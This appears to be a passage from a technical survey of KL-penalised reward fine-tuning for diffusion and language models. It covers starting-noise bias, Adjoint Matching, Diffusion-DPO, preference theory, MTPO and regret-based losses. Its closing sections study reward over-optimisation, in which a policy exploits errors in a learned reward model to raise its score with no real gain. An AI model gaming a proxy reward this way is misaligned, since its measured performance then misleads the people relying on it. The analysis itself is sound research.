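In text, the value of the prompt cancels because the user supplies the prompt and the model only has to distribute probability among the responses to it. The value of an image generator's prompt cancels in the same way, but the generator also draws its own starting noise, which may differ from image to image.

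Domingo-Enrich, Drozdzal and colleagues (2024), in *Adjoint Matching*, show what happens when training penalises each denoising step but leaves the distribution of x₀ unchanged. The optimal joint distribution of starts and images is then

p*(x₀, x_T) = p_ref(x₀, x_T) exp( (r(x_T) − V(x₀))/β ).

The factor exp(−V(x₀)/β) reduces the weight of images that come from high-value starting noise. Suppose a deterministic sampler maps half of the possible noise to image a, with a reward of 2, and the other half to image b, with a reward of 0. At β = 1, the tilted distribution would give probability e²/(e² + 1), or 0.88, to image a. But the values of the two halves equal the rewards of their images, so value and reward cancel in the exponent and the probability stays at 0.50. The penalty leads to the same result. As σ_t goes to zero, ‖difference of means‖²/(2σ_t²) becomes infinite for any change in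 the means, so the best policy is to change nothing.

A sampler that adds some noise has a smaller error. The table's first column gives the probability under the reference model that each half of the noise leads to image a. The other columns give the probabilities of image a after optimal fine-tuning at β = 1.

| Probability of a from each half | Starting distribution fixed | Starting distribution optimised |
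|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.88 |

The starting noise resembles the coin toss in the section on the soft Bellman equation. Reweighting the coin was a mistake because the policy could not influence it, but the starting noise is part of the generator, so developers can reweight it.

### Two remedies

One remedy, suggested by the last row of the table, is to use a sampler whose output doesn't depend on where it starts. V(x₀) is then the same for every start and cancels, as the value of a prompt does. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues call a noise schedule with this property memoryless. For the usual flow-matching model, with time running from 0 to 1, their schedule is σ² = 2(1−t)/t. The variance is 198 at t = 0.01, 2 at t = 0.5 and 0 at t = 1, so the early steps erase the starting noise and the later ones leave the image intact. The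 DDPM sampler is already memoryless in the limit of short steps.

Developers need the memoryless schedule only during fine-tuning. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues prove that the tuned network then samples from the tilted distribution with any sampling schedule, including a noiseless one, and that no other training schedule guarantees this. *The Reward Was in Your Data All Along* (2026) also notes that training with a schedule that isn't memoryless ties the model to that schedule.

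*Improved techniques for fine-tuning flow models via adjoint matching* (2026) explains that, because the variance is infinite at the start, programs have to cap the noise there and take smaller steps. The images also get worse when the number of steps is limited. ClipScore measures how well an image matches its prompt, and the untuned model of Domingo-Enrich and colleagues scored 24.2 with the memoryless schedule and 28.3 without noise. The model therefore trains on worse images than users will see.

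The other remedy is to optimise the starting distribution too. The best starting distribution multiplies the original probability of each start x₀ by exp(V(x₀)/β), so the deterministic sampler in the example would draw its noise from the first half 88% of the time. Uehara and colleagues' tutorial also optimises the starting distribution, so its theorem gives the tilted distribution for any noise schedule.

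ELEGANT, the method in Uehara and colleagues' paper on entropy-regularized control, implements this in three stages. It first trains a network to predict the reward from the starting noise, then trains a second diffusion process to generate better starting noise, and finally fine-tunes the main model from that noise. For numerical stability, the network predicts the mean reward instead of the soft value. The two differ by a constant only when the spread of rewards is the same for every starting point.

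One test used DNA sequences eight letters long, with a learned reward that estimated how strongly each sequence binds to a human protein. The true binding strengths were known, so the test could detect over-optimisation.

| Method | Learned reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| No KL penalty | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| PPO with a KL penalty | 0.987 | 0.84 |
| ELEGANT | 0.989 | 0.88 |

Without the penalty, the model generated the same sequence every time. ELEGANT's lead over PPO doesn't measure the benefit of optimising the start, because ELEGANT also uses the gradient of the reward and PPO doesn't. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues object that learning the start merely moves the problem to a second model. ELEGANT needs some noise in the main sampler, so it doesn't suit a deterministic one.

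### Policy gradients without a value function

The simplest algorithms never estimate V at intermediate steps. They generate images, score them, and make every denoising step of the better images more probable. DDPO (2023) did this without a penalty for moving away from the pretrained model, and DPOK (2023) added one. Flow-GRPO later applied GRPO's group averages to flow-matching models. These models normally use a deterministic sampler, whose steps have no probabilities to adjust, so Flow-GRPO first replaces it with a noisy sampler that in theory produces the same distribution of images.

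In *Diffusion Controller*, Yang, Ryu and colleagues (2026) trained Stable Diffusion v1.4 with PPO for 2,400 iterations, using batches of 64. The reward was HPS-v2, a model of human preferences between images. With LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, the tuned model's images beat the original's in 90.5% of comparisons. HPS-v2 also scored these comparisons, so the figure measures how well PPO optimised its reward, not how much people liked the images.

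Crediting every step with the final reward is correct on average but noisy, as it is for tokens. Suppose the noise at one step changes the reward by σε, and all the other steps add variation with a standard deviation of 1. Multiplying the reward by ε/σ gives an estimate of the reward's slope at this step. The estimate averages to the correct slope of 1, but its standard deviation is 1.7 at σ = 1 and 10 at σ = 0.1. The late steps are therefore the hardest to learn from, because they add little noise.

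TreeGRPO reduces this noise by generating images in a tree. Several images share their first steps and then branch, so differences between their rewards can come only from the later steps. TreeGRPO passes the rewards back to the branching points, in effect estimating the values there from samples. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) write in *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* that the drawbacks of such methods are greater complexity and sensitivity to choices such as the depth of the branches.

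### Learning the value of a noisy image

A learned value function could evaluate an unfinished image directly, but reward models work poorly on noisy images because they learn from clean ones. Many programs avoid this problem with an approximation based on Tweedie's formula, which gives the average of the clean images a noisy one might become. They compute this average from the network's noise prediction and score it with the ordinary reward model. But an average of different images is blurry. If a noisy image could become either a or b, the reward model scores a mixture of the two, whose reward may be neither 2 nor 0. Uehara and colleagues point out in their tutorial that more data doesn't reduce this error. Finishing the image many times and averaging the scores avoids it, but takes far more computation.

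VARD (2025) trains a network to predict the expected reward from intermediate images and uses it to guide fine-tuning at every denoising step. *Stitched Value Model for Diffusion Alignment* (2026) trains such a network with less compute by joining the early layers of the diffusion model, which can already process noisy images, to the late layers of a reward model, which can already score image features. The method tries many pairs of layers and picks the pair for which a linear map best converts one set of features into the other. It then trains the combined network on images with added noise, using the clean image's reward as the target.

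Joining the image model Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to CLIP, a large model that matches images with text, took about 10 hours on one GPU. The resulting value networks made one steering method 3.7 times as fast and halved its peak memory use. They also made the fine-tuning method DiffusionNFT 2.3 times as fast. They made direct training on reward gradients 1.3 times as fast and improved its results by 30% on GenEval, a test of whether images contain the requested objects in the right numbers, colours and positions.

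The stitched network learns the mean value rather than the soft value because that made training more stable. For the half-finished image that could become a or b, the mean value is 1 and the soft value is 1.43. The gap tends to be largest early in denoising, when very different images are still possible. The method is faster, but a sampler that uses these values doesn't exactly reproduce the tilted distribution.

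### Following the gradient of the reward

Many reward models for images are neural networks, so a program can compute the score's gradient, which is how the score would change if each pixel changed slightly. Text has no equivalent because tokens are discrete. Methods such as DRaFT send the gradient back through the denoising steps and adjust the model to raise the score. They learn quickly, but DRaFT has no built-in penalty for moving away from the starting model and relies on early stopping to stay near it.

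Adjoint Matching, the algorithm of Domingo-Enrich and colleagues, uses the same gradient to solve the penalised problem. Each round has three steps:

1. The current model generates images with the memoryless schedule.
2. The program computes the reward's gradient at each finished image and carries it back along the denoising path, using the derivatives of the pretrained model.
3. It trains the correction at each step to match σ² times the gradient that arrived there, divided by β.

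At the optimum, the average of these gradients is the gradient of V, so the target is the best correction from the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation, and no network has to learn V. An exact derivative of the objective would also pass back through the correction being trained. Adjoint Matching omits the terms this adds, because they average to zero at the optimum and take time to compute. In the moving-number example, the reward's gradient is 1 and stays 1 all the way back, which immediately gives the right push of 1/β.

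The experiments used 40,000 prompts to fine-tune a flow-matching model, with ImageReward, another model of human preferences, as the reward. The table shows results on test prompts with noiseless sampling. HPS-v2 was not used in training. Diversity is the average difference between images generated for the same prompt.

| Method | ClipScore | HPS-v2 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 28.32 | 17.89 | 56.53 |
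| Diffusion-DPO | 27.77 | 17.30 | 54.11 |
| DRaFT-1 | 30.95 | 24.37 | 27.39 |
| Adjoint Matching, β = 1/1,000 | 31.41 | 23.29 | 43.10 |
| Adjoint Matching, β = 1/12,500 | 31.65 | 24.49 | 37.24 |

The practical benefit of Adjoint Matching is a better trade-off between reward and diversity. With the smaller β, it scored as well as DRaFT-1 on HPS-v2 and kept more diversity, although it still lost a third of the original model's diversity. The results don't show that training reached the tilted distribution. In that distribution, at β = 1/12,500, an advantage of 0.01 in ImageReward would multiply an image's odds by e¹²⁵, which would leave hardly any diversity.

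### Diffusion-DPO and the missing path

DPO needs the probability of each output under the tuned and reference models. A preference dataset contains only finished images, not the denoising paths that produced them. Even if the paths were recorded, the probability of an image would be a sum over every path that could produce it.

Diffusion-DPO, which Bram Wallace and colleagues introduced in 2023, makes up plausible paths by adding noise to the finished images, as in pretraining. It then replaces each log-probability with a bound that depends on how well the network predicts the added noise. The implicit reward of an image becomes, up to a constant factor,

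β × (reference model's error − tuned model's error).

The loss therefore trains the model to improve on the reference's noise predictions more for preferred images than for rejected ones. Suppose the reference has an error of 0.50 on both images of a pair, while the tuned model has an error of 0.48 on the preferred image and 0.51 on the rejected one. The gap between the two images' implicit rewards is then proportional to 0.03β.

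Each log-probability exceeds its bound by some amount, so the difference between two bounds need not bound the difference between the log-probabilities. The approximation is better near the optimum. Uehara and colleagues prove that when the starting distribution is also optimised, the optimal model has the same distribution of denoising paths to a given image as the pretrained model. Both bounds are then below their log-probabilities by the same amount, and the errors cancel if the program weights the noise levels correctly. The errors are not guaranteed to cancel during training.

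This approach also avoids the starting-noise problem, because it compares finished images and never assigns a value to the starting noise. Its drawback is that the probability it uses is approximate.

The low scores in the table above come from a study by a rival method's developers. In Wallace and colleagues' own study, people preferred a version of Stable Diffusion XL trained on about 850,000 human comparisons over the original model. The two studies used different models and data, so the table doesn't show that Diffusion-DPO fails in general.

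### What a common formula explains

*Reward Score Matching*, a paper from April 2026, shows that many of these algorithms minimise the same kind of loss. A diffusion network's noise prediction is equivalent to the score, the gradient of the log-probability of a noisy image. The tilted distribution adds ∇V/β to the reference model's score. Lee, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Score Matching*, write the common loss as

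C₁ ( ‖s − (s_ref + Ψ)‖² + C₂ ‖s − s_old‖² ),

where s is the score of the model in training, s_old that of its previous version, and Ψ an estimate of ∇V/β. DDPO, DPOK and Flow-GRPO all use the same estimate, which multiplies the final reward by the noise added at each step. Adjoint Matching and DRaFT use the reward's gradient instead. DiffusionNFT is closely related but doesn't fit the formula exactly.

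The methods still differ mainly in the quality of Ψ at different steps. Estimates from rewards alone are right on average but get noisier towards the end, as in the calculation above. Estimates from gradients vary less, but many use the blurred average image and are badly wrong near the start. Lee and colleagues argue that the step weights in existing algorithms often hide these weaknesses. Their redesign for rewards without gradients spends more computation on the steps where the estimate is poor. It reached 0.97 on GenEval with an estimated fifth of the training compute reported for TempFlow-GRPO, a branching version of GRPO. For rewards with gradients, they evaluate the gradient on clean images and train more on the early steps.

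Yang and colleagues use control theory to unify the methods. Because the action in denoising is the next state, they remove actions and use Todorov's framework. They also add an empty state before the starting noise, so that the starting distribution becomes one more transition to optimise.

Their analysis shows that the unification depends on the KL divergence. The KL penalty on a whole path is the sum of the penalties on its steps, as in text, so optimising paths and optimising steps give the same images. Other divergences don't add up this way, so the two problems generally have different solutions.

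Yang and colleagues also derive an algorithm that needs no values at intermediate steps. It repeats ordinary diffusion training on generated images, giving each image a weight that rises with its reward. With weights of exp(r/β), this has the same ideal result as a KL-penalised policy gradient. The weighted method raised the win rate of Stable Diffusion with LoRA to only 61.1%, compared with 90.5% for PPO. That run used a different weighting formula, and the two methods also differed in the number of updates and the strength of the penalty. Still, a gap this large shows that a shared objective is a poor guide to the outcome of training.

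The theory also suggests leaving the pretrained network unchanged and adding the correction with a small separate network. With ordinary training on images that people had preferred, the separate network raised the win rate to 66.7%, compared with 57.7% for LoRA. With PPO, LoRA did much better than the separate network, at 90.5% compared with 69.6%. Unlike LoRA, the separate network works when a company provides a model's step-by-step outputs but not its weights.

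### Tree search with soft backups

A denoising program can save an unfinished image and return to it later. Diffusion Tree Sampling, which Vineet Jain and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses this to build a search tree of noisy images. From each image, it either follows a stored branch, favouring those with high values, or draws a new next step from the pretrained model. When it finishes an image, it updates the values along that image's path with the soft Bellman equation, replacing the expectation with an average over the stored branches.

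If an unfinished image has two branches, with values of 2 and 0, its soft value at β = 1 is 1.43. A third branch with a value of 0 lowers the estimate to log((e² + 2)/3), or 1.14. In AlphaZero's search, the average moves towards the value of the best branch as visits accumulate. A soft backup instead moves towards the soft value, because the goal is to sample from the tilted distribution rather than find the single best image. As the number of finished images grows, the samples approach that distribution. A greedy version of the method searches for the highest reward.

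Each Gaussian draw is different, so there are infinitely many possible branches. The search has to limit how fast it adds branches, or it would never return to any one often enough to estimate its value. If the search starts from an empty state whose branches are different starting noises, it also uses the backups to choose among those noises, which corrects the starting-noise bias.

### When the reference model moves

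Many recent methods train on finished images with added noise, as Diffusion-DPO does, but use a numerical reward instead of comparisons. Zhu and colleagues' Centered Reward Distillation (CRD) generates a group of images for each prompt. It subtracts the group's weighted average reward from each image's reward, does the same with the implicit rewards, and trains the model to make the two results match. The subtraction cancels the prompt's value, as in a DPO pair. CRD can also generate images without adding noise during sampling, because it doesn't need each step's probability.

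As training proceeds, the model moves away from a fixed reference, and the reference becomes a poor guide to its current behaviour. Developers therefore update the reference towards the current model from time to time, but then each round tilts a distribution that earlier rounds have already tilted. If every round reached its optimum and the reference then became a copy of the model, the distribution after k rounds would be proportional to

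p_ref(x) exp(k r(x)/β).

This is the result of a single round with β/k in place of β, so the penalty weakens as training continues. Suppose ordinary images get a reward of 2, but one in a million has a flaw that makes the reward model wrongly score it 5. At β = 1, flawed images make up 0.002% of the output after one round, 0.8% after three and 77% after five.

A second penalty, for moving away from the original model, prevents this. With penalty strengths β₁ relative to the moving reference and β₂ relative to the original, repeated rounds converge to p_ref(x) exp(r(x)/β₂). The moving reference then affects only the speed of training. With β₁ = 1 and β₂ = 0.5, the share of flawed images never exceeds 0.04%.

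CRD includes such an anchor and adjusts its strength to the rewards, so the model can learn quickly at first and has less freedom to exploit errors later. It also generates images with a separate, slowly updated copy of the model, because training became unstable when the reference followed the current model too closely. Zhu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium for GenEval and for legible text in images. They report competitive rewards, fast convergence and less reward exploitation, as measured by preference models not used in training. GN-IVO, the group method from the section on TBRM, has no such anchor, so the tilt can accumulate in the same way.

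## When preferences do and do not supply a reward to recurse on

Methods that infer a reward from human comparisons assume that people compare totals of some underlying reward. The assumption fails if no score fits the comparisons, or if people judge something other than the reward collected. Even when the assumption holds, the fitted score can be wrong for some outputs.

### Conditions for a summed reward

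Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out which preferences a sum of rewards can represent. They start from preferences between histories, which are sequences of observations and actions, and between lotteries that produce different histories with given probabilities. Four of their conditions come from the utility theory of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern:

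- Completeness: any two lotteries can be compared, even if the verdict is a tie.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: mixing A and B with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, doesn't change which is better.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

Preferences meet these conditions if and only if each history has a utility u, and the better lottery is always the one with the higher expected utility. The fifth condition is new. Putting the same step t in front of two histories must multiply the strength of the preference between them by a factor γ(t) between 0 and 1. With all five conditions, and only then, the utility has the form

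u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t) u(h).

This is the Bellman recursion for a single trajectory. Without the fifth condition, one can still define a step's reward as the resulting change in utility, but that reward may depend on everything that happened before the step. This dependence is not a problem for text, because the state already contains the whole text.

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, give an example in which the state contains too little information for any reward to express the task. A program passes through two states, with actions 1 and 2 available in each, and must choose a different action in each state. The sequences 12 and 21 are therefore good, and 11 and 22 are bad. The two good sequences together contain the same four state-action pairs as the two bad ones, so the two groups have the same total reward, and the good sequences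 cannot both have a higher total than both bad ones. The two-token example avoids this problem because the state at the second token includes the first token, so the reward can be 1 for AB and BA and 0 for AA and BB. Abel and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or shows that none exists.

A larger state doesn't help when a goal violates independence, as Bowling and colleagues show for goals with constraints. Suppose a developer wants the most helpful model whose average rate of harmful answers is at most 1%. A bold model has a helpfulness of 10 but a harm rate of 2%, so the developer must choose a cautious model with a helpfulness of 5 and no harm. Now suppose that, whichever model the developer picks, half of all requests go to a third model that always refuses. The bold mixture has a harm rate of 1%, which is allowed, and it is more helpful than the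 cautious mixture, so the preference reverses. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) derives exact conditions under which a reward can express goals with several objectives, risk-sensitive goals, and "modal" goals, which concern what the agent would be able to do.

The theorem also depends on how one derives preferences between policies from preferences between outcomes. Bowling and colleagues call one policy better if, from some point on, its histories are always preferred. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) describes this as one natural choice among many and leaves the others to future research.

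### A cycle of three outputs

A group's majority preferences can be intransitive even when each member's preferences are transitive. Suppose three annotators rank the outputs X, Y and Z from best to worst. The first ranks them X, Y, Z; the second Y, Z, X; and the third Z, X, Y. Two of the three prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X. No score r can match these majorities, because it would have to satisfy r(X) > r(Y) > r(Z) > r(X).

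A reward model trained on such data still produces scores. If every pair occurs equally often, the best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three outputs the same score and predicts that each output wins half the time against each of the others. If the data contain only the pairs X–Y and Y–Z, the fitted scores are 1.39, 0.69 and 0. The model then predicts that X beats Z 80% of the time, although annotators prefer X only a third of the time. The learned reward thus depends on which comparisons the developer collected.

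### A game between two policies

One can drop the score and look for a policy that no other policy is preferred to. In the cycle, a policy that writes each output a third of the time ties with every rival. If a reference model writes X 80% of the time and Y and Z 10% each, a rival that always writes Z beats it 62% of the time. Fine-tuning on equal fitted scores would leave that reference model unchanged.

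A policy that no rival beats more than half the time is a Nash equilibrium of a game in which two policies each produce an output and a judge picks the better one. Lang, Calandriello and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, extended this game from single responses to whole conversations. The state is the conversation so far, an action is the model's entire next turn, and the user's reply is a random transition. The judge sees two finished conversations that began from the same context. Policy π tries to maximise

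P(π preferred to π′) − β KL(π, π_ref) + β KL(π′, π_ref)

against a rival π′, which tries to minimise it.

The action value Q^{π,π′}(s,a) is the probability that the finished conversation beats one produced by π′, minus the expected penalties still to come, if the model takes turn a in state s and follows π afterwards. The conversation produced by π′ starts from the beginning and need not pass through s, so even the best turn available in a bad conversation may leave it unlikely to win.

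Once the rival is fixed, each finished conversation has an ordinary terminal reward, its probability of beating the rival. The Bellman equation for a fixed policy then applies: Q(s,a) is the expected value of the next state, averaged over the user's replies. At the equilibrium, the policy has the familiar form

π*(a|s) ∝ π_ref(a|s) exp(Q^{π*,π*}(s,a)/β).

The recursion over turns therefore still works without a scalar reward, but the terminal reward now changes with the policy, because the rival is the policy itself. One pass of backward induction is not enough, since it finds the best reply only to a fixed rival. In the cycle, the best reply to X is Z, the best reply to Z is Y, and the best reply to Y is X, so a program that always switched to the best reply would never stop switching.

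The method, Multi-turn Preference Optimization (MTPO), takes smaller steps:

π_new(a|s) ∝ π_ref(a|s)^(βη) π_old(a|s)^(1−βη) exp(η Q(s,a)),

where η is a learning rate and Q compares the current policy with itself. Lang and colleagues proved that, with suitably falling learning rates and exact action values, the policy converges to the unique equilibrium, and that its KL divergence from it shrinks at least as fast as 1/t after t updates. The practical version trains a critic that gives one value per turn and estimates advantages with GAE, as PPO does.

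### Teaching and selling

The main experiment was a simulated lesson in which one language model taught another. Google's Gemini Ultra wrote the original dialogues and judged which lessons were better. MTPO-τ, a variant that samples from a mixture of the current policy and the reference model, beat supervised fine-tuning in 91% of comparisons when the trained model had 770 million parameters and 96% when it had 3 billion. Against multi-turn RLHF, which uses the same recursion with a fixed reward model, it won 71% and 86% respectively. With a smaller model as the judge, its win rate was lower, at 59%.

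A second experiment suggests that MTPO's advantage may come from its learned preference model rather than from the game's ability to handle cycles. In this experiment a model sold cars, and the preferences came from a Bradley–Terry formula applied to the sale price, so there were no cycles. Training on the true price gave an average score of 58.4. With models learned from preference data, MTPO scored 58.6 and multi-turn RLHF 53.2. The learned preference model was evidently a better guide than the learned reward model even where a reward existed. Lang and colleagues didn't measure how often preferences in the teaching experiment were cyclic, and they describe the work, which used small models and simulated users, as a proof of concept.

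### Reward collected or distance from the best choice

A second dispute concerns what raters judge when they compare parts of trajectories. The usual assumption is that they add up the reward within each segment, its partial return. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that raters instead judge regret, the amount by which the decisions fell short of the best ones available. With deterministic transitions and γ = 1, the regret of a segment from s to s′ is

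V*(s) − (rewards in the segment + V*(s′)).

Suppose an agent gets a reward of −1 for every step until it reaches a goal. One two-step segment heads straight for the goal, and another heads directly away from it. Both have a partial return of −2, so the usual model predicts that people choose each one half the time. But the first segment has a regret of 0 and the second a regret of 4, so the regret model predicts that people choose the first 98% of the time.

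The two models also differ in what preferences can show about the reward. If every step is worth +1 instead of −1, the best policy avoids the goal forever, but comparing the partial returns of equally long segments can't distinguish these two tasks because the added constant cancels. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited regret-based comparisons always identify a reward with the right optimal policies, whereas partial-return comparisons sometimes don't.

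To test which model fits people, researchers taught subjects from Amazon Mechanical Turk a delivery game on a grid. Reaching the destination earned 50 points and hitting a sheep lost 50, while road surfaces, coins and roadblocks changed the points for each move. The regret model predicted the subjects' choices better, and the rewards learned with it led to better policies. But the regret model assumes that people recognise the best decision when they see it, which is reasonable for a small grid whose rules they have just learned and much less so for a long proof.

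Whether preferences reflect regret or partial return makes no difference when comparing two complete responses to one prompt. The starting values are equal and the final values are zero, so comparing regret is the same as comparing reward. The distinction matters for unfinished reasoning, turns in the middle of a conversation, and trajectories with random events, where partial return includes luck and regret does not.

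### Training on regret

Contrastive Preference Learning (CPL), which Joey Hejna and colleagues introduced in 2023, turns the regret model into a loss that requires no reward model or reinforcement learning. Under the KL penalty, the advantage of an action is β log(π*/π_ref), so the sum of a segment's advantages can be computed from action probabilities alone. (The original paper used an entropy bonus instead of the KL penalty, which removes π_ref.) Training raises this sum for the preferred segment relative to the rejected one. For complete responses to the same prompt, the loss is the same as DPO's.

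The difference appears in the example of the unreliable server, where a query earns 2 or 0 and an answer from memory earns 1.2. When judges compared outcomes, DPO learned to query 35% of the time instead of the optimal 31%. Judges who compare decisions weigh the query's expected reward of 1 against 1.2, regardless of the server's reply, and prefer the query 45% of the time. With these preferences, the same loss gives exactly 31%. Whether training on log-ratios is correct for tool use therefore depends on whether the judges compared outcomes or decisions.

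CPL assumes that raters imagine an optimal continuation. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, argue that the judgement depends on how the policy that produced the text, μ, would continue. They define regret as V*(s) − Q^μ(s,a) and prove that

Q*(s,a) − Q^μ(s,a) = β × the KL divergence of μ from π* over the rest of the text.

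In the two-token example at β = 1, the text A has a value of 0.494 if the optimal policy continues it and 0.2 if the reference model does. The difference of 0.294 equals the divergence at the second token. A rater comparing the unfinished texts A and B would therefore prefer B 62% of the time when imagining that the optimal policy continues them, and 69% of the time when imagining that the reference model does.

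The RePO method adds an estimate of this divergence to DPO's log-ratio. Computing the divergence properly would mean finishing every partial text many times, so the program uses the one continuation in the data and averages over the remaining steps instead of adding them up. The table shows results for Qwen3-4B. KTO learns from responses labelled individually as good or bad.

| Test | DPO | KTO | RePO |
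|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length (%) | 32.9 | 52.3 | 55.1 |
| Arena-Hard (%) | 44.5 | 63.9 | 60.1 |
| GSM8K (%) | 87.9 | 90.8 | 90.6 |
| MATH (%) | 56.7 | 67.4 | 65.5 |
| Minerva (%) | 27.2 | 25.7 | 22.4 |

RePO beats DPO on most tests, but so does KTO, which doesn't use regret. The size of RePO's lead is also uncertain. DPO scores 63.7% on MATH in a separate experiment in the paper with the same base model, which cuts the lead from 8.9 points to 1.8. The mathematics pairs are labelled by correctness, not human judgement, so the gains on them aren't evidence of how people judge.

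A more specific test supports part of the argument. Kim and colleagues cut the last 16 to 80 tokens off correct solutions and added pairs that marked the shortened version as worse. With a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the added pairs raised DPO's GSM8K score from 72.6% to 77.7%, while RePO stayed at about 80%. RePO's loss already seems to teach the model that a solution without its ending is worse, which the model trained with DPO learned from the extra pairs.

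### Mistaking an advantage for a reward

If raters judge by regret but developers fit a reward model in the usual way, the model learns advantages, which a reinforcement learning program then adds up as rewards. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) shows that this is harmless if the advantages are exact. The best action in every state has an advantage of 0, so the highest achievable total from any state is 0, and the best policy is still to take the best action in each state. Learning is also faster, because each reward shows whether the action was right.

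Estimated advantages don't have a maximum of exactly 0, which causes problems when they are used as rewards. Suppose every estimate is 0.1 too high, so the best action in each state gets +0.1. A program that can walk back and forth between two squares will then do so forever to collect more reward. If every estimate is 0.1 too low, even the best action gets −0.1, and the program heads for the nearest exit, even a bad one. Choosing the action with the highest estimate in each state avoids both problems, because adding the same constant to every estimate doesn't change their ranking.

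Knox and colleagues compared the two uses of the same estimates in 1,080 runs on small grids. The results differed in 75 runs, and in 73 of these, they had correctly predicted the better use from the sign of the most rewarding loop's total. When the training segments included steps after the end of the task, with a reward of 0, the estimates moved closer to 0, but this didn't remove the error.

Text has no loops, but errors can similarly accumulate with length. An error of +0.01 per token adds 5 to the total reward of a 500-token response but only 1 to that of a 100-token response. This risk applies to methods such as RTO that use a DPO model's implicit rewards, which are estimated advantages, as rewards for PPO.

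The same paper reinterprets a common way of training chatbots, in which developers collect ratings of single replies in the middle of conversations and then maximise each reply's score, ignoring later turns. This is short-sighted if the score is a reward but correct if it is an advantage, because an advantage already accounts for future rewards. The teaching experiment tested something close to this with a baseline in which the labelling model rated single turns by their effect on the whole conversation, in effect estimating action values. Training on complete conversations with a fixed reward model beat this baseline in 55% of comparisons with the smaller model and 82% with the larger one. Lang and colleagues suggest that such effects are hard to judge from a single turn, and that any estimate becomes outdated as the policy changes. Treating the scores as advantages therefore makes the method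 consistent without ensuring that the ratings are accurate.

### When the learned reward is wrong

Even if people do judge by reward, the reward model will score some outputs wrongly, and a backup treats a false score exactly like a true one. Suppose the reference model writes a certain output with probability 0.001, the reward model gives it 5, and every other output gets 0. Its true reward is also 0. The tilted distribution gives it

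0.001 e^(5/β) / (0.999 + 0.001 e^(5/β)),

which is 13% at β = 1 and 96% at β = 0.5. The measured average reward rises to 0.65 and 4.8, while the true average stays at 0. The error also spreads to the beginning of the text. At β = 1, a partial text that leads to the flawed output 10% of the time has a soft value of 2.76, so every token on the way there looks like a good choice. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, also describes RLHF as an exponential tilt and argues that it can amplify errors when the learned reward is out of line with true quality.

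The game between policies does not protect against this. Suppose the preference model wrongly predicts that the flawed output beats every other output with certainty, and that the others all tie with one another. Against any rival policy, the flawed output's chance of winning is then 0.5 higher than any other output's. At β = 0.05, it again gets 96% of the probability.

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton at OpenAI measured this effect in 2022. They used a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges to label the data for smaller reward models, whose scores were then optimised. As optimisation continued, the small model's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose and then fell. The large model's score followed d(a − b d) for best-of-n sampling and d(a − b log d) for reinforcement learning, where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model,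 and a and b are fitted constants. Larger reward models and more data delayed the decline. A KL penalty did not improve the large model's score at a given divergence, so in these experiments it worked much like stopping early. In 2024, Rafailov and colleagues found similar curves, often within the first pass through the data, for DPO and two related methods, so the problem remains even without a separate reward model.

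How much a KL penalty can help depends on how common extreme errors in the learned reward are. In *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), Thomas Kwa, Drake Thomas and Adrià Garriga-Alonso proved that if the errors are heavy-tailed, a policy can reach an arbitrarily high learned reward with an arbitrarily small divergence and no gain in true quality. For example, suppose the chance of an error above t is 1/t². Shifting 1% of the policy's probability to outputs with errors above 10,000 raises the average score by at least 100 at a divergence of 0.13. Shifting 0.1% to outputs with errors above a million raises it by at least 1,000 at a divergence of 0.02. If the chance were e^(−t) instead, the first shift would require a divergence of about 100. With heavy tails, the average of exp(R/β) is infinite for every β, so the soft value doesn't exist. Kwa and colleagues searched for extreme scores in existing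 reward models and found results consistent with light tails. This makes the worst case less likely for those models, but the example of the single flawed output doesn't depend on heavy tails.

Developers can also collect new comparisons from the current policy and retrain the reward model, which exposes outputs that the old model scored too highly. Lorenz Wolf, Robert Kirk and Mirco Musolesi tested repeated rounds of this in 2025. Over-optimisation generally decreased from round to round as the reward models improved, but each additional round brought smaller gains. Restarting the policy from the original model every round was safest. Policies that continued from an earlier round often failed to recover if they had already over-optimised.
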